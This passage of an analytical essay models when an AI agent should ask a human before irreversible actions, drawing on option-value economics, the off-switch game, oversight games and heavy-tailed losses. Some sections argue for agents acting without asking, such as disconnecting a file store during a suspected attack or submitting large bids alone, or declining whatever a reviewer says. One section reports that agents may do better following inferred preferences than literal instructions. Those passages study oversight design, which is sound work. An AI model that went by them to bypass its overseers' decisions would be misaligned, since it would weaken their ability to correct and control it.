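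To train it, Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points from a test environment called ToolSandbox. From copies of each point, they made the agent take every permitted kind of step for one turn, then let it finish the task freely. The recorded value of asking therefore reflects what the agent later did with the answer, so the formula needs no extra term for option value.

The controller raised the overall score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by up to 0.0575. It also scored about 0.15 and 0.14 higher than two rival decision rules, which Liu and colleagues had adapted to their setup. But the penalty for an unauthorized irreversible act is the same whatever the act destroys, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn to treat irreversible steps differently, not whether it would ask more readily about a $200,000 folder than about a $20 one.

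### A question leaves the action open

An agent that asks first can still act later, but it cannot undo an irreversible action. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, describe the same asymmetry in the land model. An owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it later, but once the owner develops it, the choice is permanent and any later information has no economic value.

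An agent that asks before deleting the only copy of a folder can still delete it later, but if it deletes first, the owner's answer can't bring the folder back. In the example with gains and losses of 100, the same answer is worth 40 before the action and nothing after it. If the agent only moves the folder to the trash, a late answer keeps most of its value until the trash empties, so the agent can move the folder first and tell the owner afterwards.

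The asymmetry explains why an answer has to come before an irreversible act. It doesn't add to the answer's value, because the 40 already reflects it.

Asking a question leaves the right action open, but the agent can still take the wrong one later. In Liu and colleagues' data, 4.3% of the runs that began with a question included an unauthorized irreversible act, compared with 3.7% of the runs that began with an irreversible step. The two groups started from different sets of decision points, so the figures don't show that asking made things worse.

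### Evidence that arrives without a question

So far, the only way to learn more has been to ask. Suppose instead that a company will find out at the end of the month whether an auditor wants a folder. There is a 5% chance the auditor will want it, in which case permanently deleting it would cost $2,000. Otherwise, clearing out the folder is worth $10. Nobody in the company knows more than this today.

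Deleting the folder now has an expected value of minus $90.50. Asking someone costs $2 and reveals nothing. If the agent leaves the folder until the end of the month and then deletes it unless the auditor has asked for it, the expected value is $9.50.

The basic model gives declining a value of zero because it treats leaving the folder alone as final. When evidence is on its way, leaving the folder alone has an option value of $9.50, which a calculation with only *c*, *p*, *L* and *B* leaves out. Irreversibility therefore gives the agent a strong reason to hold off in this example, but not a reason to ask, because a question helps only if the human knows something that the agent doesn't.

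Waiting is equally pointless if nothing new will turn up. According to the OECD chapter, option value depends on uncertainty that time or research can reduce. If the person who made the folder left years ago and wrote no notes, the agent will know no more at the end of the month than it does today.

An agent can also look for the evidence itself. In their study of agents that share one person, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is to search up to a certain number of times, then submit a question if the searches fail. As the burden of asking grows, that number rises without limit, provided each search has some chance of success. In the file store, the agent might open the folder, read the access log and check for a second copy before it takes up anyone's time. These steps are all reversible, so they leave every later choice open.

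### Choices that depend on this one

When an action limits what people can do later, the estimated loss should also include the lost option value as a separate item. Suppose the folder holds an export from the company's old accounting system. If the company needs the export's reports, rebuilding them will cost $2,000. The company also has a 10% chance of returning to the old system next year, and having the export would save it $30,000 on the move. That possibility adds an expected $3,000 to the loss from deleting the folder, which lowers the asking threshold from 0.1% to 0.04%.

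The $3,000 has to be added to *L* if the agent estimates *L* from the cost of rebuilding the reports, but it is probably already included if the estimate is based on what the company would pay to keep the folder. Tang and colleagues use a definition of a question's value that avoids this problem, because it counts all the agent's later decisions, not just the next one.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) draws on Arrow and Fisher to work out what an agent should keep in its memory. In one example, a joint release requires one project to be complete and another to have a valid audit receipt. The agent's saved notes record whether the first project is complete but omit the receipt. On a scale where getting every decision wrong gives a loss of 1, an agent without notes has an average loss of 3/8. The notes reduce this to 1/4, and reading the receipt in an archive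 reduces it to zero. The ability to read the archive is therefore worth up to 1/4 as long as the archive exists. If the agent deletes the archive to save space, that value is lost, even though nobody was using the receipt at the time.

Users also change their minds partway through a job. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the user's revised request, no later plan can fully satisfy that request. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it implies that an agent arranging a trip should leave the non-refundable booking until last, so the user has more time to object.

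In one set of experiments, the user's instructions changed while an agent worked through jobs of 12 to 15 steps. When the agent went back only to the first step that conflicted with the new instructions, the results were about as good as when it started over, and it discarded about one fifteenth as many completed steps.

It is hard to say how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes two studies. In one, of forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right. In the other, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value respondents put on being able to wait and learn came to more than 75% of what they would pay on average. The survey was small, and both studies concern settings very different from file stores. For most folders, the agent probably has more to gain from better estimates of *D* and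 *u*.

### When doing nothing is irreversible too

The argument for waiting assumes that the choice will still be available later. But a supplier's discount may expire at noon, or a failing disk may corrupt more files each hour, and then declining to act can't be undone either. Suppose the agent asks about the action that gains or loses 100, and the answer comes after the chance has gone. Asking is then worth less than zero, because it gains nothing and still interrupts the human, while acting without asking is worth 20.

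The climate economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a government deciding whether to cut a long-lived pollutant faces two irreversible commitments. The pollution stays in the air for a long time, and money for cleaner power stations can't be recovered once spent. Waiting for better science avoids committing the money but lets more pollution build up.

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a planner who can pay once to reduce emissions of a pollutant that builds up over time. When there is little uncertainty about how the pollutant will build up, there is no simple case for either waiting or acting, because spending the money and letting pollution accumulate are both commitments. When there is enough uncertainty, the planner should cut emissions at once. They contrast this with an earlier model of Pindyck's,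 which also includes irreversibility and uncertainty, but in which greater uncertainty about the social cost of pollution is a reason to delay.

A rule that an agent must ask before every irreversible action therefore ignores the irreversible losses that waiting can cause. Suppose a server's disk is nearly full. Deleting old logs is irreversible, but so is losing the customer orders that the server will reject once the disk fills up. The orders saved are part of *B*, so the agent has to compare the sizes of the two losses.

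### When learning is a reason to go ahead

Some information comes only from acting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of a country that doesn't know whether it has oil. The deeper it drills, the more likely it is to find out, but drilling destroys part of the land. In their model, the best plan is often to develop part of the land as a test, whereas the value of waiting always favors developing all of it or none.

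Software agents can often test an irreversible action on a small scale instead of asking a human. Suppose an agent is about to email 10,000 customers, and there is a 5% chance that the message contains an error that would cost the company $1 per recipient. Sending it to everyone has an expected loss of $500, so it is well worth spending $2 to ask a human first. Sending it to ten customers first has an expected loss of 50 cents. If a faulty message would bring a quick complaint, the agent learns as much from the test as from asking, at a quarter of the cost, although it can't take back the ten emails. The test doesn't help if the customers stay silent, or if one faulty message is enough to do serious harm.

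Economists have also found limits to the *irreversibility effect*, the idea that someone who expects to learn more later should commit to less now. Fisher and Hanemann prove it for a choice between developing all the land and developing none. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when the owner can develop any fraction of the land. Larry Epstein had shown in 1980 that the effect doesn't always hold, and gave conditions on the benefits that guarantee it. Saphores and Carr report that Kolstad found the effect depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and how learning happens, as did Alistair and David Ulph (1997). Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) also found that it depends on people's attitudes to risk.

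These results show that expecting to learn more tomorrow isn't always a reason to take a smaller step today. The prospect of learning is a reason to keep choices open, but it can also make a bold step safer, because people will be able to correct it. In all of these results, a free answer still has a value of at least zero to a single decision maker, who can always ignore it.

Suppose the company starts checking the trash every week and recovers 99% of wrongly moved folders instead of 95%. For the $2,000 folder, the error cost of using the trash falls from $109.50 to $29.90, and the asking threshold rises from 1.8% to 6.7%. Because the company will learn more later, its agent should ask less now. The weekly check can't recover a folder that the agent has permanently deleted.

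## Does the rule still hold when the human errs or waiting does harm?

The formula *p\** = *c*/*L* assumes a human who answers at once and is never wrong. Approval steps in common agent software make much the same assumption, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out. Real reviewers miss some errors, block some good actions and take time to reply. The threshold for asking usually still falls as the stakes rise, but it starts higher, and in some situations it stops falling well above zero. At very high stakes, even a reviewer's approval may not justify the action.

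### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Let the *catch rate*, *h*, be the probability that the human stops a wrong action when asked about it. Let the *false-block rate*, *f*, be the probability that the human stops a right one. If the agent always follows the answer, asking is worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L* − *c*.

Acting is still worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and declining is still worth zero.

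Compared with acting, asking saves *phL*, the part of the expected loss that the reviewer prevents. It costs *c* plus (1 − *p*)*fB*, the benefit lost when the reviewer blocks a right action. Asking is therefore better than acting when the agent's doubt is above

*p\** = (*c* + *fB*)/(*hL* + *fB*)

and better than declining when the doubt is below

((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*)/((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *h*)*L*).

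For a perfect reviewer, with *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, these limits are the familiar *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*B*. The upper limit then doesn't depend on *L*, because the reviewer stops every wrong action. When *h* < 1, both limits fall as *L* grows, because *L* appears only in the denominators. The upper limit now falls too because a share 1 − *h* of wrong actions gets through, and the damage they do grows with the stakes.

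Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of wrong deletions and 5% of right ones, a question costs $2, and clearing out a folder is worth $50. For the $2,000 folder, the asking threshold is 0.28%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect reviewer. False blocks cause most of the difference, because each question about a right deletion loses $2.50 on average (5% of $50), more than the $2 cost of asking.

A reviewer's mistakes also make their answers less valuable. Asking can be the best choice only if *c* is below (*h* − *f*) × *BL*/(*B* + *L*), which for this reviewer is 75% of the limit for a perfect one. If a reviewer stops 30% of the agent's wrong deletions but also 30% of its correct ones, asking them has no value even when *c* is zero, because *h* − *f* is zero.

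### When even a yes is not enough

The table shows what an agent should do when it sees a 1% chance that a deletion is wrong and can ask the reviewer who stops 80% of wrong deletions and 5% of right ones.

| Error cost (*L*) | Asking threshold | Decline above this doubt | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 24% | 88% | $49.30 | $44.99 | Act |
| $2,000 | 0.28% | 10% | $29.50 | $41.03 | Ask |
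| $200,000 | 0.003% | 0.11% | −$1,950.50 | −$354.98 | Decline |

The agent's confidence is the same in all three rows. It should act alone if an error would cost less than about $560, ask if it would cost between that and about $22,500, and leave the folder alone if it would cost more.

In the last row, the reviewer's approval lowers the agent's doubt from 1% to 0.21%. On a $200,000 folder, that still leaves an expected loss of about $424, against a gain of $50. Higher stakes lower the threshold for asking, but at these stakes even approval isn't enough to justify acting. The agent should leave the folder alone whatever the reviewer says, so asking wastes $2.

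The company can make asking worthwhile again in several ways. The agent could first open the folder or look for a second copy, which might bring its doubt below 0.11%. A reviewer who catches about 98% of errors would also be enough. Or the agent could propose moving the folder to the trash instead, which cuts the cost of an error to about $10,000 and makes asking the best choice again.

The $20 folder has the opposite problem. The agent is so rarely wrong that even after the reviewer says no, there is still an 86% chance that deleting the folder is right. By its own estimate, the agent would do better to go ahead. That is a good reason not to ask in the first place, but it doesn't entitle the agent to overrule the answer, because a person who says no may also be refusing permission.

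Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this pattern holds more generally. Their agent relies on a stored fact, such as a shipping address it saved sixty days ago, and can proceed, use resources to verify the fact, or abstain. If the agent's belief stays fixed while the harm from acting on a false fact rises, the agent should proceed until the harm reaches a first threshold, verify between the first and a second, and abstain above the second.

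The proof covers an agent that minimizes expected loss and has one check available. The check must be right more often than not, and equally reliable whether the fact is true or false. The losses from checking and from abstaining stay fixed. In the file store's terms, *h* is the check's reliability, *f* is 1 − *h*, and *B* is the loss from abstaining. *L* is the loss from acting on a false fact minus the loss from abstaining, because *L* is measured against not acting.

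Suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is out of date. Holding the parcel costs $10, and a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time. The agent should ship without checking if a misdelivery would cost less than about $17, check if it would cost between $17 and $206, and hold the parcel if it would cost more. If the check cost more than $5.76, it would never be worth making, and the agent should switch directly from shipping to holding as the cost of a misdelivery rises.

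If a perfect check costs less than the probability that the fact is true times the cost of abstaining ($7.20 here), verifying stays the best choice however high the stakes go. If it costs more, verifying is never better than the best alternative. Asking therefore becomes insufficient at high stakes only because the reviewer can err. Wang and colleagues, who also tested a tool built on this analysis, conclude that an agent must be able to decline directly, without running a check first.

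### When the benefit grows with the stakes

In the file store example, the benefit stays at $50 while the cost of an error rises. For many decisions, both rise together. An agent that submits bids for a company may gain $1,000 from a good bid and lose $2,000 from a bad one, or gain $100,000 and lose $200,000 on a larger contract.

As *B* and *L* grow in proportion, the $2 cost of the question becomes negligible, and the threshold approaches *fB*/(*hL* + *fB*). This floor depends only on the reviewer's error rates and the ratio of benefit to loss. With the same reviewer as before, it is 3.0% for any bid whose potential loss is twice its potential gain.

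| Benefit and error cost | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, *h* = 80% and *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $20 | 10% | 15% |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| $100,000 and $200,000 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

Asking a human about a good $100,000 bid carries a 5% chance of losing the contract, which costs $5,000 on average. An agent that sees a 2% chance the bid is wrong should therefore submit it without asking. Asking would give some protection against a $200,000 loss, but it would leave the company about $1,700 worse off on average.

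Many managers would object to that, and they might be right, because the calculation assumes a blocked bid is lost for good. In practice, a reviewer can ask for more evidence, and the agent can supply it before the deadline. If nine in ten of the good bids a reviewer blocks go out later at full value, the effective false-block rate is 0.5% and the floor is 0.3%. A company that wants its agents to ask more about large decisions should therefore make rejections easy to revisit.

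### When waiting does harm

The cost of asking, *c*, includes a fixed amount for delay, but in an emergency the harm from waiting may grow with the stakes.

Suppose an agent sees a program rapidly encrypting the company's files. It is probably ransomware, which criminals use to lock files and demand payment, but it may be an encryption job started by someone in the company. The agent can disconnect the file store. If the program is ransomware, disconnecting saves $100,000. If it isn't, disconnecting makes the staff lose a morning's work, worth $20,000. Someone can answer a question within ten minutes, but by then an attack would have destroyed more files. Allowing for the chance of a false alarm, the delay costs about $4,000 on average.

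Let *d* be the average harm from waiting as a share of *L*, which is 20% here. If the reviewer never errs, asking costs *c* + *dL*, and the threshold is

*p\** = (*c* + *dL*)/*L* = *c*/*L* + *d*.

The first term shrinks as the stakes rise, but the second stays the same, so the threshold never falls below *d*. In a company ten times as large, a needless disconnection might cost $200,000 and the ten-minute delay $40,000. The threshold is 20% in both companies, but without the harm from waiting it would be 0.01% in the smaller company and 0.001% in the larger.

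The agent should therefore disconnect the file store at once and explain afterwards, even if there is a 10% chance that it will stop everyone's work for nothing. The case for acting without asking is stronger when reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer stops 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, the threshold for asking rises to 43% doubt, because wrongly blocking the disconnection leaves the attack running.

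There is no such floor if a delay does the same harm whatever the size of the decision. The company can also lower *d* by having someone on call who answers in five minutes, which roughly halves it if the damage is steady. Better still, the agent can ask in advance whether it may disconnect the file store when it sees such a program, so nobody has to answer during the attack.

### The off-switch game

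AI safety researchers arrived at the same calculation by asking when a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once without asking, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The model assigns no penalty to waiting.

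Let *U* be the action's value to the human, which she knows and the robot doesn't. A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without her, the robot gets max(E[*U*], 0), the better of acting and switching itself off. The gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This gain has the same form as the option value of undeveloped land, and it is never negative for the same reason. If *U* is either a benefit *B* or a loss *L*, the gain is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*, which is also the value of a perfect answer in the file store example. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten multiplies the gain by ten, so if there is any doubt, the gain outweighs any fixed penalty for deferring once the stakes are high enough.

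The gain from waiting depends on the human's choice being evidence about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, she would sometimes stop a good action and sometimes a bad one, so waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is likely to press the switch at the wrong time. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, they show that the gain from waiting is

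*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × Pr(override).

Here *R* is how strongly, on average, the human's permission responds to changes in *U*, and an override is a human choice that goes against the robot's best guess. The gain is negative if the robot is sure and the human often overrides it for poor reasons. Likewise, with a file store reviewer who stops 80% of wrong deletions and 5% of right ones, even a free question about the $2,000 folder loses money if the agent's doubt is below 0.16%.

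The bell curve is unnecessary. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever its beliefs and however the human errs. They are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the probabilities that the human decides correctly when the action is good and when it isn't. In the file store these are 1 − *p*, *B*, *L*, 1 − *f* and *h*, so the value of asking is what the paper's formula gives minus the cost of a question.

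However, *h* may depend on the stakes. The fallible human in the original game errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more errors. If *β* is $20, she stops a $20 error 73% of the time and a $200 error more than 99.99% of the time. She lets through an average loss of at most about $5.60 per wrong action, no matter how much the error costs. With such a reviewer, asking would remain sufficient however high the stakes, and the agent with a 1% doubt would ask about the $200,000 folder.

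Whether reviewers behave like this depends on what they can see. A lawyer who hears that a folder may contain the only records behind a disputed contract will probably look harder. But if the agent has overlooked the contract too, its request looks like any other request to delete an old folder. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A company therefore has to measure *h* on cases in which the agent is wrong. Until it has done so, it seems safer to assume that the catch rate doesn't improve with the stakes.

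### An agent that is too sure

All of these models give an agent a reason to ask only if it has some doubt. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a human's tastes from her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible human, and that it shouldn't defer even to a rational one if communicating lowers the payoff. In the file store example, an agent with no doubt would be below any positive threshold, so it would never ask.

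In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned the human's tastes from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only its best estimate of those tastes, it never deferred. When it also tracked how wrong the estimate might be, it sometimes did, and rough approximations of that uncertainty led to much the same decisions as the most accurate method. So an agent can fail to ask because it stores only a best estimate, even if its designers set *c*, *L* and *h* correctly.

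Making an agent doubt everything is a poor remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful to the human, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes related work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others, in which, if a human isn't perfectly rational, an agent can do better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions.

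That result depends on the agent having a good model of her preferences. *The Veto Variable* lists overconfidence as one of the conditions that weaken the case for deferring. An agent that underestimates both its own error rate and the reviewer's skill will calculate that it shouldn't ask, and it can't detect the mistake from the formula. So *h* and *f* should come from the company's records, not from the agent's opinion of its reviewers.

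### What the human knows and whether they look

Even a perfectly rational reviewer will give wrong answers if the agent has information that the reviewer lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the agent can ask questions without penalty.

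| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The agent does better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Her policy stays the same, but the average payoff rises to 1.75 because she no longer blocks the old code on version 1.0.

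The agent has 50% doubt about both kinds of code but asks only about the kind that can lose 5 rather than 1, as a threshold that falls with the stakes would imply. But asking too often does harm because it gives the decision to someone who lacks a relevant fact, not because it interrupts them, since asking itself carries no penalty.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision. When neither does, giving the human more information can lead the agent to ask less often under the best policy, although the extra information never lowers the payoff the two can reach together.

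Reviewers may also approve requests without looking at them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can correct the agent only if it asks and she oversees. If she would trust it anyway, asking adds a burden without changing what the agent does. In the threshold formula, *h* is then zero, so asking isn't worthwhile at any level of doubt or stakes.

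Both sides can get stuck, because the agent has no reason to ask a human who never looks, and the human has no reason to spend effort looking if the agent never asks. Neither gains by changing alone, even when changing together would leave both better off.

Overman and Bayati show that training can lead to a better arrangement. They built 144 tasks with risky and safe steps, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and rewarded both the agent and its overseer for avoiding harm and needless questions and checks. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked nearly all of the risky steps. But the overseer was a second language model standing in for a human, and it learned alongside the agent for the same reward. People with other work to do may not behave the same way.

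Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which a robot and its operator fail to coordinate. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a top shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. Given the collapse, going ahead has an expected value of −840 units for the operator. She can't see the bracket and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. On that belief, pulling the item has an expected value of +49, so she would approve it without checking. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100 units and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

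If the operator knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the grasp as soon as it asked. The robot isn't sure how much she minds damage, so asking would then be worthwhile if the chance that she would object was above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold also falls as the harm grows, but it applies to the chance that she would object instead of the robot's doubt about the hazard, since the robot already knows about the bracket.

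Tong proposes making the robot's questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. In a repeated version of the game, the operator can learn from the stacks that fall, or the robot can ask about a hazard even though she will ignore the question the first time. She then knows what its questions mean and can stop the next dangerous grasp.

The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. If it could also decline, it would probably leave the item on the shelf, since it expects the grasp to bring down the stack.

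## What happens to the threshold when the worst errors are rare and very large?

So far, every folder has had one known error cost, but in practice the agent often can't tell what a folder is worth. Suppose 99% of wrong deletions cost the company $10, because someone has to redraw a chart, and 1% cost $100,000, because the folder held the only copy of a contract.

### The average error and the typical one

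The right figure for *L* is the average loss from a wrong deletion, because the expected loss from acting is the probability of an error times that average. For a $2 question, the average loss of about $1,010 puts the asking threshold at 0.2%, whereas the typical loss of $10 would put it at 20%.

Suppose the agent estimates a 1% chance that deleting each of 10,000 folders is a mistake. If it sets its threshold using the typical loss, it deletes them all without asking and makes about 100 errors. About 99 of these cost $10 each and one costs $100,000, so the total is roughly $101,000. Asking about every folder would have cost $20,000.

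Losses like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, very large ones make up most of the average. This makes the average hard to estimate from experience. A company that estimates *L* from its first 100 wrong deletions has a 37% chance of having seen no $100,000 loss, in which case it will set the threshold at 20%. If it has seen two, it will set the threshold at 0.1%.

The average must also cover only the errors, not all the folders. Suppose one folder in 1,000 holds a contract. The company wants to keep every contract and 10% of the other folders, which are worth $10 each. Contracts are 0.1% of the folders but about 1% of the errors. Averaging over all the folders gives an *L* of about $110, but the correct figure is about $1,000.

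An agent that can tell the two kinds of folder apart shouldn't use the average. If 100 folders in the batch of 10,000 hold contracts, it should ask about those and delete the rest. The questions cost $200 and the remaining errors about $990, compared with $20,000 for asking about everything. Finding out what a folder holds is therefore worth almost as much as the $2 it costs to ask a human about it.

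### When the average has no limit

The standard example of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^*α*, for *x* of at least *m*.

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. Losses above $1,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100 if *α* is 2, but only ten times rarer if *α* is 1. The average loss is *αm*/(*α* − 1) when *α* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. In the table, the smallest loss is $10 and asking a human costs $2.

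| Tail exponent (*α*) | Median loss | Average loss | Asking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12.60 | $15 | 13% |
| 2 | $14.14 | $20 | 10% |
| 1.1 | $18.78 | $110 | 1.8% |
| 1.01 | $19.86 | $1,010 | 0.2% |
| 1 | $20.00 | Infinite | 0% |

The median loss rises by less than $8 from the first row to the last, while the threshold falls from 13% to zero. When *α* is 1, losses between $10 and $100 add about $23 to the average, as do losses between $100 and $1,000 and every further tenfold range, so the sum grows without limit.

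If the threshold is zero and the reviewer never errs, the agent should ask about every deletion that carries any doubt. But if the reviewer misses a fixed share of errors, asking also has an infinite expected loss, and the agent should decline to delete. It can still ask if the share of errors the reviewer misses falls fast enough as the errors get larger, as it does for the human in the off-switch game who errs mostly when little is at stake.

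Agents' losses show some signs of becoming more heavy-tailed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They also note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could therefore cause the same error at thousands of companies at once, and none of those companies would foresee this from its own records.

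### Weitzman's dismal theorem

No company can lose an infinite amount of money, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued that something close to an infinite average loss follows from ordinary statistics whenever people have to estimate the risk of a disaster from limited evidence.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society that doesn't know how much climate change will reduce its future consumption. The society is risk-averse, so a loss of a given size hurts more the poorer it already is. Suppose the change in consumption follows a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very rare, but the society must estimate the curve's width from a finite number of observations. Averaging over all the widths the evidence allows gives Student's *t* distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has tails that shrink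 as slowly as a Pareto distribution's.

As the possible disasters get worse, their probability shrinks as an inverse power of their size, while the harm from losing one more unit of consumption grows exponentially. The harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the amount society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption. This floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of ruin, just as economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. If the value is 100 times a person's consumption, roughly the usual figure for a single life, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Nobody knows the right figure for a whole civilization. The *dismal theorem* states that,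 for any fixed number of observations, the price of guaranteed future consumption grows without limit as this value does. More data gives a better answer for a given floor, but a low enough floor will still dominate the answer.

An agent's designers face a milder version of this problem. The company has good records of common errors but almost none of the worst ones, so its estimate of *L* may depend mostly on its assumptions about errors that nobody has seen.

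### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a test for whether the dismal theorem applies. Suppose a planner ignores earthquakes with less than a 1% annual chance and concludes that nobody should build within 100 meters of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, rare earthquakes may matter a great deal, but there is still a best policy. If it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy, which is the case the theorem describes.

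A company can run the same test on *L*. In the example with charts and contracts, adding a one-in-a-million chance that an error costs $10 million raises the average loss by only $10, so the threshold barely moves. With the Pareto distribution and an exponent of 1, each tenfold increase in the largest loss included adds another $23 to the average, and the threshold keeps falling.

Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail alone does not make the price of guaranteed consumption infinite. In a simplified version of the model, the price is infinite only if a standard measure of risk aversion is greater than one plus the tail exponent. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for all large falls and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. If the exponent is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4,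 which is higher than economists normally observe and higher than the value of 2 in Weitzman's own illustrations.

This evidence is reassuring about the kinds of disasters that countries have already had, but it is less informative about new kinds, which were Weitzman's main concern. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophes than to the particular mathematics.

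Nordhaus's side of the argument seems stronger for most office agents, because the damage they can do has a practical limit. He also argues that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice of policy. Likewise, *L* should include only losses that a human's answer could prevent. If a contract would be lost in a fire whether or not the agent asks about a folder, that loss should not affect the threshold.

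### Tiny chances of vast harm

Weitzman worried that the theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay the $10 trillion however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, usually called *Pascal's mugging*. If tiny probabilities matter, a large enough claimed harm could rule out almost any action. According to the paper, the objection doesn't apply to AI as a whole, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for it are far from tiny. But an agent working through a file store may well face tiny probabilities of disaster.

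Suppose someone leaves a note in a folder warning that deleting the folder will cost the company $1 trillion. If the agent gives the note a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected loss from deleting the folder is $1,000. Asking a reviewer costs only $2, so a single note does little harm. But if the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, asking still leaves an expected loss of $200, more than the $50 the company gains from deleting the folder. The agent should then leave the folder alone, and anyone who could put such a note in every folder could stop the agent's work completely.

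One remedy is to put an upper limit on losses. With a Pareto exponent of 1 and a limit of $100,000, the average loss is $102 and the threshold is 2.0%. Raising the limit to $100 million lowers the threshold only to 1.2%. But if the exponent is 0.5, the same increase lowers the threshold from 0.1% to 0.003%, so the choice of limit largely determines how often the agent asks. This is why Weitzman objects to arbitrary bounds, which replace an infinite average loss with a finite one that depends on a limit nobody can justify.

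Some systems implicitly limit how bad an error can be rated. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents that use tools, scores the consequence of a wrong action from 0 to 1. Whoever sets the scale has to decide what counts as 1, and the agent then treats anything worse as equally bad.

An assumed limit on damage is much easier to defend when the damage really is limited. Weitzman accepts that the problem goes away when there is strong prior knowledge of such a limit, for example because a risk affects only a small part of what a person owns. A company can create this situation by giving its agent a spending limit or access to only one department's files, though the agent can then do less.

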